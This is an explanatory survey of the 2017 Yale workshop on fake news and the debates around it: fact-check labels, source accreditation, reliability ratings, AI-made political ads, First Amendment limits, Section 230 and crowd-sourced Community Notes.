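# The 2017 "Fighting Fake News" Workshop at Yale and Its Report

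## The workshop of March 2017 and its report

In March 2017 the Information Society Project and the Floyd Abrams Institute for Freedom of Expression, two centres at Yale Law School, held a workshop on "fake news". They invited academics, news publishers and online platforms (services such as Facebook, YouTube or Wikipedia that host or rank what their users post). A report on the workshop followed. The Information Society Project studies how law and new information technology affect each other. The Abrams Institute works on free speech and press law, and is named after a lawyer who helped represent the New York Times in the Pentagon Papers case of 1971.

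There is little public information about the workshop and even less about its report. Nothing below comes from the report's text, and web searches found no published description of its contents, although scholarly databases and newspaper archives may hold one. This section therefore cannot give the report's authors, date or recommendations. There is a short first-hand account of what was probably the workshop, and plenty of evidence about why people were holding such meetings that spring.

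### The 2016 election

Invented news is an old problem. *Combating Fake News* (Lazer, Baum and colleagues, 2017) reprints a passage from a 1925 Harper's article about the mischief a "news faker" could do with access to the press wires. The US presidential election of November 2016 made the subject urgent, largely because of what people had shared on Facebook. According to *Managing the Misinformation Marketplace* (Manzi, 2019), false articles favouring Donald Trump were shared 30.3 million times and those favouring Hillary Clinton 7.6 million times. Manzi also cites BuzzFeed's finding that the twenty most-shared false stories of the campaign drew more engagement than the top stories from major news outlets. One claimed that the Pope had endorsed Trump. Another, which its author made up in fifteen minutes and six million people saw, described thousands of fraudulent Clinton votes in an Ohio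 warehouse.

An online conspiracy theory that the Democratic Party ran a sex-trafficking ring out of a pizzeria led to death threats against the owner, and a man fired a gun inside the restaurant. In January 2017, US intelligence officials concluded that Russia had used fake news, along with digital thefts and leaks, to tilt the election towards Trump.

*Fake News and the First Amendment* (Calvert, McNeff and colleagues, 2018) recounts how the argument over what to do about fake news became partisan almost at once. In December 2016 Clinton called fake news an epidemic and backed some federal legislation against it. The former congressman Ron Paul replied, in effect, that the war on fake news was the real danger, because it would end in a government-approved gatekeeper for political opinion. By February 2017 Trump was calling CNN and MSNBC fake news. German politicians had also proposed legislation,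 and Britain had opened an inquiry.

It was much less clear how much harm the false stories had done. A count of shares does not show how many people read a story, believed it or changed their vote because of it. Lazer and colleagues estimated that Americans shared about as much news from dubious sources as from a single mainstream outlet such as the New York Times, but they similarly cautioned that this measured what people passed on, not what they consumed. Researchers who met at Oxford in February 2017 said that the scale of the problem was still unknown, and several thought the alarm might be overblown if fake news mostly reached a small group already inclined to believe it.

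### What the terms mean

Trump's usage is one reason the phrase "fake news" is awkward to use. First Draft's *Understanding and Addressing the Disinformation Ecosystem*, from a December 2017 workshop, calls the phrase "woefully inadequate". Even writers who apply it only to false stories, not to stories they dislike, disagree on whether an honest mistake counts.

Rogers (2017), in *Wikipedia and Intermediary Immunity*, defines fake news to include both intentional and accidental inaccuracy in factual reporting. Manzi's definition is similar but requires that readers would reasonably believe the false statement. Gonzalez and Schulz (2017), in *Helping Truth with Its Boots*, exclude honest mistakes. They are concerned with information that is knowingly false or intentionally misleading, and above all with sites that copy the look of journalism without doing any of the checking.

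Calvert and colleagues define fake news even more strictly. An article must look and read like real news and contain at least one important, checkable factual claim that the publisher knows is false. They borrowed the knowledge requirement from libel law. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the Supreme Court defined "actual malice" as publishing a statement either with knowledge that it is false or with reckless disregard of whether it is. Calvert and colleagues leave out reckless disregard, so a site that prints a damaging rumour without caring whether it is true may have acted with actual malice but has not published fake news by their definition. The story about the Pope does qualify, because its creators knew it was false, it might well have swayed some voters, and the Pope had said that he would not endorse anyone.

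The disagreement over definitions matters when choosing a remedy. Suppose a newspaper names the wrong suspect an hour after a shooting and corrects itself that evening. The first version is fake news under the definitions of Rogers and Manzi, but not under those of Gonzalez and Schulz or Calvert and colleagues. A remedy aimed at liars would not help the people who read that version, while one aimed at all errors would also apply to honest reporters.

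From here on, "fake news" means false information presented as news, with each author's position on honest error given where it matters. "Misinformation" means false information, whether or not anyone intends to deceive, and "disinformation" means false information that someone spreads in order to deceive, so all disinformation is also misinformation. Levi (2020), in *Media Literacy Beyond the National Security Frame*, instead uses "misinformation" only for falsehoods that arise or spread by mistake, or that nobody has tied to a strategy, so that the two categories do not overlap.

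The First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech and of the press, restrains the government but not private companies. Syed (2017) explains this in *Real Talk About Fake News*, adding that the lawyers who wrote the big platforms' rules had nevertheless trained in First Amendment law and absorbed its values. Facebook may therefore delete or demote a false political story that Congress could probably not ban.

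The other is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, under which courts generally do not treat a platform as the publisher of what its users post. If a Facebook user defames someone, that person can sue the user but usually not Facebook. A separate statute, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), covers copyright. According to Syed, Congress wanted both to encourage platforms to take down offensive material and to keep fear of lawsuits from pushing them into deleting lawful speech.

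Together, these rules left American platforms in 2017 almost entirely free to decide whether to remove a false story, because the law rarely required or prevented removal. Anyone who wanted something done about fake news in the United States had to talk to the companies, which were present at the Yale workshop.

### The Yale meeting

The first-hand account is a June 2017 blog post, *Discussing fake news and the NSA lawsuit at Yale*, by Jacob Rogers and Zhou Zhou, two lawyers at the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts Wikipedia. They wrote that Rogers attended a panel at Yale Law School on 7 March about fake news and false information online, with academics, news publishers and online platforms.

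They did not name the hosts or give the event a title, and they called it a panel, not a workshop. It was probably the workshop, since the law school, the season and the three groups of participants all match. The foundation also had standing ties to Yale. By November 2017, according to WashingTech (2017), Tiffany Li, a resident fellow of the Information Society Project, was leading a joint Wikimedia and Yale Law School initiative on online intermediaries. However, no second source has been found to confirm the match, and Rogers is the only participant whose name is known.

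Rogers and Zhou's post summarized the discussion in one paragraph. The panel discussed how the problem is complicated because some people spread falsehoods on purpose while others make honest mistakes. It considered crowdsourcing as one solution, using Wikipedia to examine why some such projects succeed with motivated volunteers who have real power over the result. It also discussed automation, including the idea that software and human reviewers together might do better than either alone. The post gives no detail on this idea, but Wikipedia was already an example, with bots that undo many bad edits within minutes and volunteers who deal with much of the rest.

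This is useful, but it is one paragraph by one party, and a Wikimedia lawyer would naturally remember the part about Wikipedia. The paragraph doesn't mention Section 230 or the First Amendment, which is odd for an event at a law school. Perhaps the panel said little about law, or perhaps two lawyers writing for a general audience left it out.

So far, there is no documented case of a later work relying on the report. The most likely places to find it cited are the essays on fake news that the *Yale Law Journal Forum* published on 9 October 2017. Rogers wrote one of them, and David Schulz, then the Floyd Abrams Clinical Lecturer in Law at Yale, co-wrote another. Neither essay mentions the workshop or the report. Rogers's definition of fake news matches the panel's interest in honest error, but as a Wikipedia lawyer, Rogers could easily have arrived at it without the panel. If the report came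 out after October, the essays could not be expected to cite it.

### The other meetings of early 2017

Two meetings held in the month before the Yale workshop have fuller records. On 11 February the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, at Oxford, held a workshop and published a summary, *How can we combat fake news?* (2017), with a list of sixteen participants. Most came from the news business or universities. The participants included Marty Baron, executive editor of the Washington Post, and managers from Google and Facebook who dealt with publishers.

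Many of the participants agreed that platforms had some duty to act, but they disagreed about what the platforms should do. Several worried that pushing individual news providers down in search results and feeds was a step towards censorship. Others wanted the platforms to behave more like editors. The participants agreed more easily about the financial incentives. Fabricated stories earned advertising revenue, and their anonymous publishers lost nothing when the truth came out, so some participants proposed trying to influence advertisers.

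A week later, on 17 and 18 February, researchers from Harvard and Northeastern universities held a conference at Harvard Law School. This was a more academic affair, and much of it concerned psychology and the way stories move through networks. Seven authors drew on the work of nineteen presenters to write the final report, *Combating Fake News*. It lists four possible ways to reduce fake news:

- warn users that a story may be fake
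- offer them a correction from a source on their own political side
- stop ranking algorithms from responding to promotion by bots
- have platforms reduce the promotion of the few sites that may produce most of the false stories

Lazer and colleagues had the highest hopes for demoting fake news sites. If platforms dampened just a few websites, they wrote, the problem "might drop precipitously overnight". They based this on early findings that a small set of sites and very active accounts produced most of the fake news on Twitter. The Oxford discussion suggests a limit to this approach, because much of what worried participants was partisan or state-backed material that mixes truth with falsehood. Demoting a list of websites will not do much about such material, since demotion is easiest to aim at sites that invent everything.

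The Harvard and Northeastern conference also produced a research agenda. It called for including more conservatives in the discussion, working more closely with journalists, and sharing data for studying social media. It also proposed a Wikipedia-like store of crowdsourced and curated information that reporters could use when a story broke. Wikipedia also drew interest at the Yale workshop three weeks later. Unlike the Yale report, the conference report can be traced in later work. Levi, for instance, cites it among the evidence that teaching people to judge media critically has support across the political spectrum.

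The documents only partly support crediting Yale with bringing in the law. The Shorenstein Center's *Combating Fake News* (2017) records that a law professor, Cass Sunstein, was the keynote speaker at the Harvard and Northeastern conference, although the participants still listed law school academics among the people to reach out to next. UCI Law, at the University of California, Irvine, also held an international conference on what fake news is and how fighting it might harm freedom of expression and dissent. On 23 March, two weeks after the Yale panel, Harvard Law School hosted another discussion, the Berkman Klein Center's *Fake News, Concrete Responses* (2017), whose organisers complained that solutions had been "in short supply".

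The record shows that a lawyer for Wikipedia at the Yale workshop discussed with publishers and other platforms a system in which volunteers already corrected false information every day. The legal arguments appeared seven months later in essays in the *Yale Law Journal Forum*, and they belong to the essayists rather than the workshop. Rogers defended the immunity that lets Wikipedia leave corrections to its users. Syed, a lawyer at BuzzFeed and a visiting fellow at Yale Law School, wanted a better theory of how platforms should govern what they amplify. Gonzalez and Schulz began with the problem that readers who see a link in a feed cannot tell whether anyone checked the story, and proposed that private bodies accredit news sources that follow set methods of verification.

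## Labelling reliable and unreliable news

A label leaves a false story in place and gives the reader a reason to doubt it. In 2017 labels appealed to people who wanted platforms to act but feared censorship. *Faking News*, which the writers' organisation PEN America launched in the same week the Yale essays came out, warned against giving governments new powers over false news and against asking platforms to block particular content. PEN America preferred to give readers fact-checks and teach them to judge news for themselves. The First Amendment was another reason to prefer such measures, because it left the government little room to regulate false political speech.

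### Facebook's and Google's labels

Facebook announced its labelling system in December 2016. Users flagged stories they thought were false, and outside fact-checkers such as PolitiFact, Snopes and the Associated Press (AP) reviewed them. If the checkers found a story inaccurate, Facebook labelled it "disputed", and the label appeared wherever people shared the story. Publishers used Google's "Fact Check" tag, which became available worldwide in April 2017, on their own articles to show that a fact-checker had verified the information.

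Gonzalez and Schulz suspected that the companies had hired outsiders so that nobody could accuse them of deciding what was true. Conservatives still attacked Facebook's programme immediately, calling it a "disaster for news coverage" that would bring back biased gatekeepers.

Speed was also a problem for labelling. On 14 June 2017 a gunman shot at Republican members of Congress who were practising baseball in Alexandria, Virginia. False stories circulated within minutes, and one widely shared tweet blamed the shooting on a call for "more blood on the streets", which it falsely attributed to the former attorney general Loretta Lynch. A thorough check often takes hours or days, according to *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)*, and there are too few checkers to examine every claim. By the time a label appears, many people have already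 read the story and have no reason to go back to it.

Caplan, Hanson and Donovan (2018) added in *Dead Reckoning* that people tend to find a story more accurate when it carries no label, which psychologists call the implied truth effect. If fact-checkers label only three out of ten false stories, readers may assume that the other seven were checked and found accurate.

Facebook had dropped the "Disputed" tag by December 2017, a year after announcing it. It kept the fact-checkers and tried other wordings, including "False Information – Checked by independent fact-checkers". In January 2025 its parent company, Meta, announced that it would replace the fact-checkers in the United States with notes written by users.

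### Whether warnings work

The best evidence on fact-check labels is more favourable than this history suggests. Martel and Rand (2024), in *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers*, pooled 21 experiments with 14,133 participants. Participants judged a mix of true and false news posts, either with no labels or with warnings on a high proportion of the false posts. The warnings cut belief in false headlines by 27.6% and sharing of them by 24.7%. Among those who trusted fact-checkers least, the reductions were 12.9% and 16.7%.

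These results answer much of the objection about bias, at least as it concerns readers' behaviour. People who say they distrust fact-checkers still take some notice of them. *Partisan Fact-Checkers' Warnings Can Effectively Correct Individuals' Misbeliefs About Political Misinformation* (2025) even reports that conservatives responded particularly well to corrections from fact-checkers on the other political side, though liberals showed no such pattern. Party still matters in some studies. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026), a literature review, cites survey experiments in which Facebook's and Twitter's labels had less effect on Republicans.

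The experiments provide much less evidence about coverage, the share of false posts that get a warning. Martel and Rand's participants saw warnings on most of the false posts, which no platform has managed. If a warning reduces belief in a false post by about 28%, and fact-checkers reach one false post in ten, average belief in false posts falls by only about 3%. The implied truth effect could make that reduction smaller. Judging posts in a survey also differs from scrolling through a feed. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) describes a study of real Twitter labels, which found that labels overall did not change how much people interacted with posts, although well-explained warnings could reduce interaction.

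Meta reported that at least 53% of European users who were about to share a labelled post changed their minds when they saw the warning, according to *Fact-checking works* (2024), a page that the Spanish fact-checking organisation Maldita.es has since updated. The figure comes from real use but has no comparison group, so some of those people might have stopped at any pop-up that asked whether they were sure. Maldita.es also has an obvious interest in showing that such warnings work.

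Wrong labels also do damage. The 2026 review describes a "tainted truth effect", in which a mistaken warning lowers trust in an accurate story. *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception* (2025) reports an experiment in which people saw headlines with labels from Ground News, a service that marks the political bias of news outlets. Willingness to share fell most when the researchers reversed the labels. This analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that readers react to a label without being able to tell whether it is right. Labels therefore have to be right very often.

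Martel does not think labels are enough. In *Warning labels from fact checkers work* (2024), an article about the research, he said platforms should also be able to demote or remove more harmful content.

### Certifying the source

Gonzalez and Schulz wanted to accredit news sources for how they work, rather than judge stories one at a time. Even the best newspapers would still make mistakes, but readers would know that somebody had tried to check the story. Gonzalez and Schulz thought that people could judge conduct more objectively than truth, and with less partisan quarrelling. Joining would be voluntary, and the government would not be involved.

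An outlet would have to meet three standards:

- **Ethical principles.** It accepts general principles of good journalism. The Society of Professional Journalists, for example, has a one-page code built on seeking the truth, minimising harm, acting independently and being accountable.
- **A discipline of verification.** It tests information before publication by rigorous and open methods. These might include finding several sources, asking the people in a story for comment, saying which key facts are unknown and correcting errors in public.
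- **Published practices.** It writes down its own working rules and publishes them, and similar outlets must consider them reasonably rigorous.

The last standard lets a small local site work differently from the New York Times. It also gives established outlets some say over who may join them. Caplan and colleagues raised this concern about any test of trustworthiness based on the habits of large newsrooms. They gave the example of Global Voices, an international network of media activists that cannot always publish details about its authors because doing so would put some of them at risk.

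Some media lawyers also advise against written standards, because a libel plaintiff can present any departure from them as evidence of negligence. Gonzalez and Schulz accepted that risk because they thought the press had so little credibility left that written standards would help it more than hurt it.

Gonzalez and Schulz offered three models for the certifying body. Under the university model, a news organisation evaluates itself and submits its written policies, and a committee of journalists from other outlets decides whether it passes. The accreditor repeats the review periodically and can fine the organisation, put it on probation or withdraw the label. This suits organisations with a proper newsroom, but many don't have one. In one survey of 438 small digital news sites, 241 had three or fewer full-time staff. For such organisations, Gonzalez and Schulz suggested certifying individual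 journalists, who might take an examination, pledge to follow certain practices and answer to a disciplinary committee, much as lawyers do.

The third model is kosher food labelling, which certifies the product. A newspaper could put a similar label on its reporting but not on its opinion columns. Before private certifiers existed, between 40% and 65% of the meat advertised as kosher by sellers in New York City was not kosher. The fraud was profitable because other meat was cheaper and looked the same. By the time of the essay, more than 40% of new food products carried a kosher label, although less than 2% of Americans are Jewish. The kosher food industry was worth over $17 billion in 2009.

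The comparison with kosher labels depends on news having similarly committed customers. Kosher labels took hold because a core of vigilant buyers cared a great deal about them, and other shoppers later came to associate them with cleanliness. Gonzalez and Schulz admitted that news has never had such a core, but they hoped that people who subscribed to newspapers after the 2016 election might become one. Someone scrolling past a headline has much less reason to look for a label than someone buying meat under religious dietary rules.

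Platforms could make up for inattentive readers by using accreditation as one factor in ranking and showing accredited work higher, without having to endorse outlets or judge individual stories. Gonzalez and Schulz thought this would particularly help smaller publishers, which were vulnerable to unexplained changes in Facebook's ranking. Even at the Chicago Tribune, where each Facebook post reached 25,000 to 50,000 people in early 2016, some posts reached as few as 4,000 a year later.

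Outlets would pay for the labelling, as film companies pay for age ratings and universities pay their accreditors, and would cover the cost with revenue from extra traffic and advertising. Platforms might give accredited publishers a larger share of advertising revenue, and advertisers might buy space only from them. The scheme would be hard to start, because outlets have little reason to pay for a label until platforms use it in their rankings, and platforms have little reason to use a label that few outlets carry. Gonzalez and Schulz expected platforms to act out of self-interest, since users dislike being duped, but they said that the funding needed more research.

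One case they raised shows how accreditation would differ from fact-checking. Suppose the AP is accredited and reports that a city will retest its water after complaints from residents. Another site reprints the article word for word under the headline "City admits water is poisoned". The article is accurate, but many people will see only the headline. Under the proposal, a copy loses the AP's label if another site changes the text or headline. The accreditor could enforce this through trademark law, as private certifiers often do. If the platform's software detects the change, it ranks the altered version below the original, without anyone having to check whether the water is poisoned.

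The answer is less satisfactory if the second site is accredited, because the false headline will appear under the site's reliability label until enough people complain. A fact-checker could label that headline directly, though perhaps a day late.

### Source ratings in practice

Researchers have tested a similar system run by NewsGuard, an American company. Its journalists score news sites out of 100 on nine criteria, such as whether they cite sources properly and separate news from opinion. Unlike Gonzalez and Schulz's accreditor, NewsGuard also rates sites that would never apply for accreditation. According to *Friends as Sensors* (2026), its scores are stable over time and agree with other sets of ratings. But the scores are for whole sites, not individual articles, and they can't help with a false post that contains no link.

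Aslett, Guess and colleagues (2022) tested NewsGuard's ratings in *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality*. In May and June 2020 they paid a random group of Americans to install NewsGuard's browser extension, which put a green shield beside links to reliable sites and a red one beside links to unreliable sites. They surveyed 3,337 people at the end and tracked the browsing of 968. After about three weeks, the shields had made no detectable difference to what people read on average, or to their belief in popular false claims about Covid-19 and Black Lives Matter. The study was precise enough to rule out effects as small as a tenth of a standard deviation.

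This is partly because most participants had little to improve. More than 65% had visited no unreliable news sites in the weeks beforehand. Among the 10% with the worst news diets, the average reliability score of the news they read rose by 5.4% while the extension was working and by 8.6% in the two weeks after its free version ended. These readers most need such labels, but the result is only suggestive because the group was small and the researchers had not planned the comparison in advance.

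A newer experiment helps explain why ratings alone have so little effect. For *Frictions in News Consumption* (2025), Braghieri, Levy and Trachtman recruited more than 3,000 Facebook users in early 2025 and recorded which news pages they followed. One group received NewsGuard's reliability ratings, another received a list of pages they could follow or unfollow with one click, and a third received both.

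The ratings alone had no detectable effect. The list alone led 73% of the people who saw it to change which pages they followed, and it made their selection less partisan overall but not detectably more reliable. Together, the list and the ratings raised the average reliability of the pages people followed by 0.21 standard deviations, roughly the gap between participants with and without a college degree. People with both added an average of about two pages, compared with 0.09 for people with the ratings alone.

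The improvement was still there four weeks later. The list also seems to have changed what people read, since following a page through it more than doubled the chance of visiting that outlet's website over the next month. But the researchers chose which new pages to list and excluded low-reliability outlets. Their participants were also older and more often college-educated than the average Facebook user.

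Many people in the experiment did need the information. Of those who followed mostly unreliable pages, 31% believed that their pages were highly reliable. But they acted on a rating only when it had a button next to it. Experiments that ask people to judge a post can miss this failure to act. *How Heuristic Credibility Cues Shape Perceived Credibility on Social Media*, a meta-analysis, includes one such experiment, in which credibility badges made people better at telling true information from false.

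These results weaken the case for Gonzalez and Schulz's proposal as a way to influence readers. Labels that readers ignore could still help a platform's software rank news, but neither experiment tested that.

Two schemes have put parts of the idea into practice. By early 2018 Facebook and Google had joined the Trust Project, a coalition based at Santa Clara University, and agreed to show its "Trust Mark" beside participating news organisations. The Journalism Trust Initiative, which Reporters Without Borders launched in 2018, is closer to accreditation because news outlets disclose their working methods against a common standard and outside auditors can certify the outlets.

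NewsGuard now charges readers $4.95 a month for its browser extension, which was free until July 2020. The people who pay are probably not those who most need reliability ratings. NewsGuard says that it covers more than 13,000 sites and also shows ratings beside the sources in ChatGPT's and Gemini's answers.

### AI-made political videos

Disclosure labels rely on the people who make the content to add them. By 11 October, the Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI in the campaign for the November 2026 US midterm elections. More than 70% of them did not disclose the use of AI, according to *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026).

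The true share is probably higher. Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) explains that the researchers found some of the videos by searching for AI disclaimers, so videos that disclosed their origin were easier to find. No federal law requires such a disclaimer. Gil's *$137 Million Has Been Spent on AI-Generated Ads Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that thirty states have some requirement.

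Even if everyone followed a disclaimer rule, viewers would learn only how a video was made. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* makes the same point about health information, where an "AI-generated" label shows where content came from but not whether it is true. One disclaimer would fit very different campaign videos. Some campaigns used AI only to replace stock footage, such as a handshake. An advertisement for Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate for the Senate in Texas, showed an invented version of his opponent, James Talarico, writing in a Bible with a crayon and giving a speech about God and gender that Talarico never gave.

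People also disagree about who has to disclose. In August 2026 New York's Democratic Party complained to the state elections board about AI-generated advertisements from Bruce Blakeman, the Republican candidate for governor. Blakeman's campaign replied that satire needs no disclosure. Caplan and colleagues noted that by 2017 several fake news sites had similarly added small-print disclaimers calling their stories satire, probably because platforms made allowances for parody.

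## Legal limits, platform immunity and correction by users

A disclosure rule leaves a false video online, but banning the video would be much harder because the First Amendment protects a good deal of false speech, including most political lies.

### Why the law rarely bans false news

American courts presume that a law is invalid if it restricts speech because of its content. In *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), the Supreme Court held that any such law must pass "strict scrutiny", which requires the government to show that the law serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary. Manzi explains that a ban on false news would almost certainly face this test, because nobody could apply the ban without reading an article and deciding whether it was true.

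The Supreme Court had said several times that false statements of fact have no constitutional value, which had seemed to leave room for an exception to First Amendment protection. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), it declined to create a general exception for such statements. The case concerned the Stolen Valor Act, which made it a crime to claim falsely to have received a military medal. Justice Kennedy, writing for a plurality, objected that the Act covered every such lie, even one whispered at home, whether or not it hurt anybody. He warned that if Congress could punish those lies, it could draw up a list of subjects on which lying was a crime. He also noted that the government could publish a database of actual medal recipients, which would restrict speech less. The concurring justices agreed that the Act went too far but would have accepted a narrower law against lies that cause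 specific harm.

Narrower laws of this kind already cover fraud, perjury, defamation and false reports of terrorist attacks. Most fake news falls outside them because it harms the electorate in general. A voter misled by the story about the Ohio warehouse, for example, has no legal claim against its author. Someone defamed by a story can sue for libel, but a public official must prove actual malice, and a private person must usually prove negligence and a real injury. The case may take years, the author may be anonymous, and Section 230 usually prevents suing the platform instead. Several states have banned false campaign advertisements, but by 2019 courts had struck down every such ban that had been challenged.

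### The case for more regulation

Manzi thinks this leaves voters poorly protected, and that *Alvarez* is based on a mistake. Kennedy wrote that "the remedy for speech that is false is speech that is true". Manzi accepts this for ideas, which people can weigh against each other, but not for facts that readers cannot check. False stories look like news and are often more outrageous than the truth, so people share them more. A correction may never reach those who believed the story, and it does not help readers who have stopped trusting any news.

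Whether true speech can counter false speech matters legally because, under strict scrutiny, the government may not restrict speech if a less restrictive remedy would work. Manzi argues that if true speech does not work, the government may try something stronger. The law already protects listeners who cannot check what they hear by barring sellers from lying about their products and witnesses from lying in court.

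Manzi draws part of this diagnosis from the Yale workshop's report, cited as *Fighting Fake News*. The article is therefore a documented case of later work relying on the report, contrary to what the opening section says. In footnotes, Manzi credits the report with the observations that bots push the same false story through many sources so that it looks widely accepted, sometimes until it "trends", and that platforms' algorithms create echo chambers by showing people what they are likely to enjoy. Manzi also cites the report when discussing proposals to teach media literacy and fact-checking, which Manzi considers inadequate. The footnotes do not show whether the workshop's participants agreed on any of these points.

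Manzi would amend Section 230 so that platforms kept their immunity only if they took reasonable steps against unlawful content. But Manzi concedes that this change would not cover most fake news, because a false story that defames nobody is usually lawful. A direct ban might in theory survive a legal challenge if it covered only widely shared stories in the months before an election, but prosecutors and plaintiffs would struggle to identify the publishers and prove what they knew.

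Manzi therefore proposes that states license journalists, as they license doctors and lawyers. Licensed journalists would have to investigate reasonably, report accurately and keep up their training. A state board could revoke the licence of a journalist who negligently broke these rules, but it could not fine them. Anyone could still publish without a licence.

Calvert and colleagues oppose regulating fake news because it would give the government power to define the truth, though they do not defend fake news as valuable. The government could use that power against its critics. A state board would still have to judge whether political reporting was accurate, even if the penalty were only the loss of a licence rather than prison. In 2017 the president was calling CNN fake news, and a board of political appointees might have used complaints about the network to punish it. Calvert and colleagues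 open with a passage from *Areopagitica*, which John Milton wrote in 1644 against the licensing of printing.

Manzi's diagnosis is stronger than the proposed licensing scheme. People who invent stories for money would not apply for a licence, so the scheme would work only if readers preferred licensed journalists. The licence would therefore act as a label, and the experiments with NewsGuard's ratings suggest that most readers would take little notice of it. Gonzalez and Schulz's private accreditors could give readers the same information without a state board.

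### Rogers's defence of immunity

Where Manzi would make immunity conditional, Rogers argued in October 2017 that weakening it would make false information worse. The argument depends on how Wikipedia works:

1. Section 230 and the DMCA protect the Wikimedia Foundation from most liability for what volunteers write, so it does not have to review their work.
2. Because the foundation can stay out of editing, the volunteers write and enforce the rules. One of these is the verifiability policy, which requires sources for what an article says.
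3. Volunteers who control the rules feel that the encyclopedia is theirs, and this motivates them to correct errors.
4. With enough motivated people checking, somebody finds most mistakes, including deliberate ones.

If courts or Congress made the foundation liable for the content, it would have to take control of it. The volunteers would lose their independence and, Rogers feared, their reason to contribute.

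The volunteers also built ClueBot NG, a program trained to recognise bad edits using more than 60,000 examples classified by people. At the time of the essay, it was set to catch about 40% of improper edits, leaving the rest for people to find. Wikipedia had over 7,500 editors who had each made more than 10,000 edits. Volunteer administrators could also lock an article under attack, as they did when the comedian Stephen Colbert encouraged viewers to deface articles.

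Rogers counted only about a dozen notable falsehoods that had lasted for some time on Wikipedia in its nearly sixteen years. But the count comes from Wikipedia's own list of notable vandalism, which can't include errors that no one has noticed. Outside studies are better evidence of Wikipedia's accuracy, including a 2005 comparison in *Nature* that found its science articles close in accuracy to those of the Encyclopaedia Britannica.

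There is less evidence that ownership explains this success. In surveys, editors mention control over their work, along with belief in the mission and enjoyment of the community. Rogers also pointed to Nupedia, an encyclopedia written by vetted experts. It grew slowly, and Wikipedia, which began as its side project, soon overtook it. But Nupedia also kept out almost everyone who might have helped, so its failure doesn't show what would happen if an open encyclopedia had a more cautious host.

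Rogers gave two cases as warnings. In *Cross v. Facebook*, a man who ran a record label sued Facebook over posts that accused him of mistreating contractors, two of whom had fallen asleep at the wheel and crashed. He said Facebook had violated his right of publicity, which lets people control the commercial use of their name or image. In 2016 a California trial court let this claim go ahead because it treated publicity rights as intellectual property, which Section 230 does not cover. Rogers worried that anyone could use this reasoning to challenge accurate but unflattering reports on a page with advertisements.

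An appeals court reversed the relevant part of the decision in August 2017, two months before the essay came out. Rogers acknowledged the reversal in a footnote but thought the concern remained. Even the original ruling would have posed a limited threat to Wikipedia, which carries no commercial advertising.

In *Mavrix v. LiveJournal* (2017), a photography company complained that its pictures had appeared on LiveJournal, a blogging site where volunteer moderators helped to shape the content. A federal appeals court said that these volunteers could count as LiveJournal's agents. If so, LiveJournal might lose its protection under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, and the law might treat it as knowing whatever they knew. A platform could then reduce its legal risk by having no moderators. The case was about copyright, but the same volunteers often deal with false news too.

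Rogers thought Facebook and Twitter could learn from Wikipedia. They might pay experts to identify the important groups among their users, hold a public discussion to find principles those groups agreed on, and then build tools for volunteers to apply those principles. He conceded that this had "not been tested". By 2021, Twitter, now X, had begun trying a different form of user correction.

### Community Notes on X

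X's Community Notes system lets volunteers write short corrections or explanations for other people's posts. A note appears publicly only if enough volunteers with different views rate it helpful. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about content, describes the method in *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* (2026). Meta adapted the method from X's public code.

The software examines how contributors rated earlier notes and finds the division that best explains their disagreements. It has no information about anyone's politics. In the United States the division may well be between left and right, but elsewhere it might be between admirers and critics of a football star. The software then favours notes that people on both sides find helpful. If fifty contributors on one side praise a note and everyone on the other side rejects it, it will probably stay hidden,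 while a note with ten supporters on each side may appear.

This rule keeps out many partisan or badly sourced notes. The Oversight Board also cites research in which the combined judgements of ordinary people were nearly as accurate as those of professional fact-checkers. That research is evidence about crowds more than about the notes themselves. Notes also often rely on the work of professional fact-checkers, whose articles are among their most cited sources.

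Notes reduce both engagement with posts and their spread once the notes appear. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025) followed 40,078 posts from March to June 2023 for which contributors had proposed notes. Using records of each post's engagement before and after a note appeared, the researchers compared posts that received notes with a "synthetic control", a combination of other posts that had been spreading in a similar way.

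But many notes arrive late. One analysis cited by the Oversight Board found that notes appeared an average of 65.7 hours after the original post, and another found an average delay of 26 hours. *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* (2023) warned that notes may appear too late to affect the early stage, when a post spreads fastest. The two studies are compatible, because if a post gets 80% of its shares before the note appears, a note that halves the remaining shares reduces the total by only 10%.

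Most proposed notes never appear. Between January 2021 and January 2025, only 8.3% reached "helpful" status, and 87.7% were still waiting for more ratings. Some of these did not deserve to appear, since the system is meant to reject weak notes. But another study looked at misleading posts for which someone had proposed an accurate note, and found that users never saw the note on 74% of them. Contributors tend to write notes on their opponents' posts and to rate notes from their own side as helpful, so agreement may be hardest to reach on the most divisive claims.

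The delays and missing notes matter most in an emergency. VOX-Pol's *Crowd-Sourced Content Moderation* quotes the think tank Demos as saying that Community Notes "failed to mitigate" the false information that fuelled the riots in Britain in the summer of 2024. One problem was that users mostly could not see the notes.

### Meta's version

When Meta replaced its American fact-checkers with users' notes in 2025, it also dropped the penalties attached to fact-checking. Posts that fact-checkers rated false could lose reach, but a note has no effect on a post's distribution or on what its author earns. According to Meta's *Community Notes PAO* (2026), the company still removes falsehoods likely to contribute directly to imminent physical harm or to interfere with political processes such as elections.

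Contributors must be over 18 and have an account more than six months old, and every note must link to a source. Contributors can write notes on opinions and on politicians' posts, which Meta had not let fact-checkers rate. They cannot add notes to paid advertisements.

By September 2026, more than 1.4 million Community Notes contributors in the United States had produced more than 50,000 published notes on Meta's Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Over 200 million Americans saw at least one note in July. Mündges (2026), in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, compared the 50,000 notes with Meta's continued use of fact-checkers in the European Union, where it put their labels on about 49 million pieces of content in 2025.

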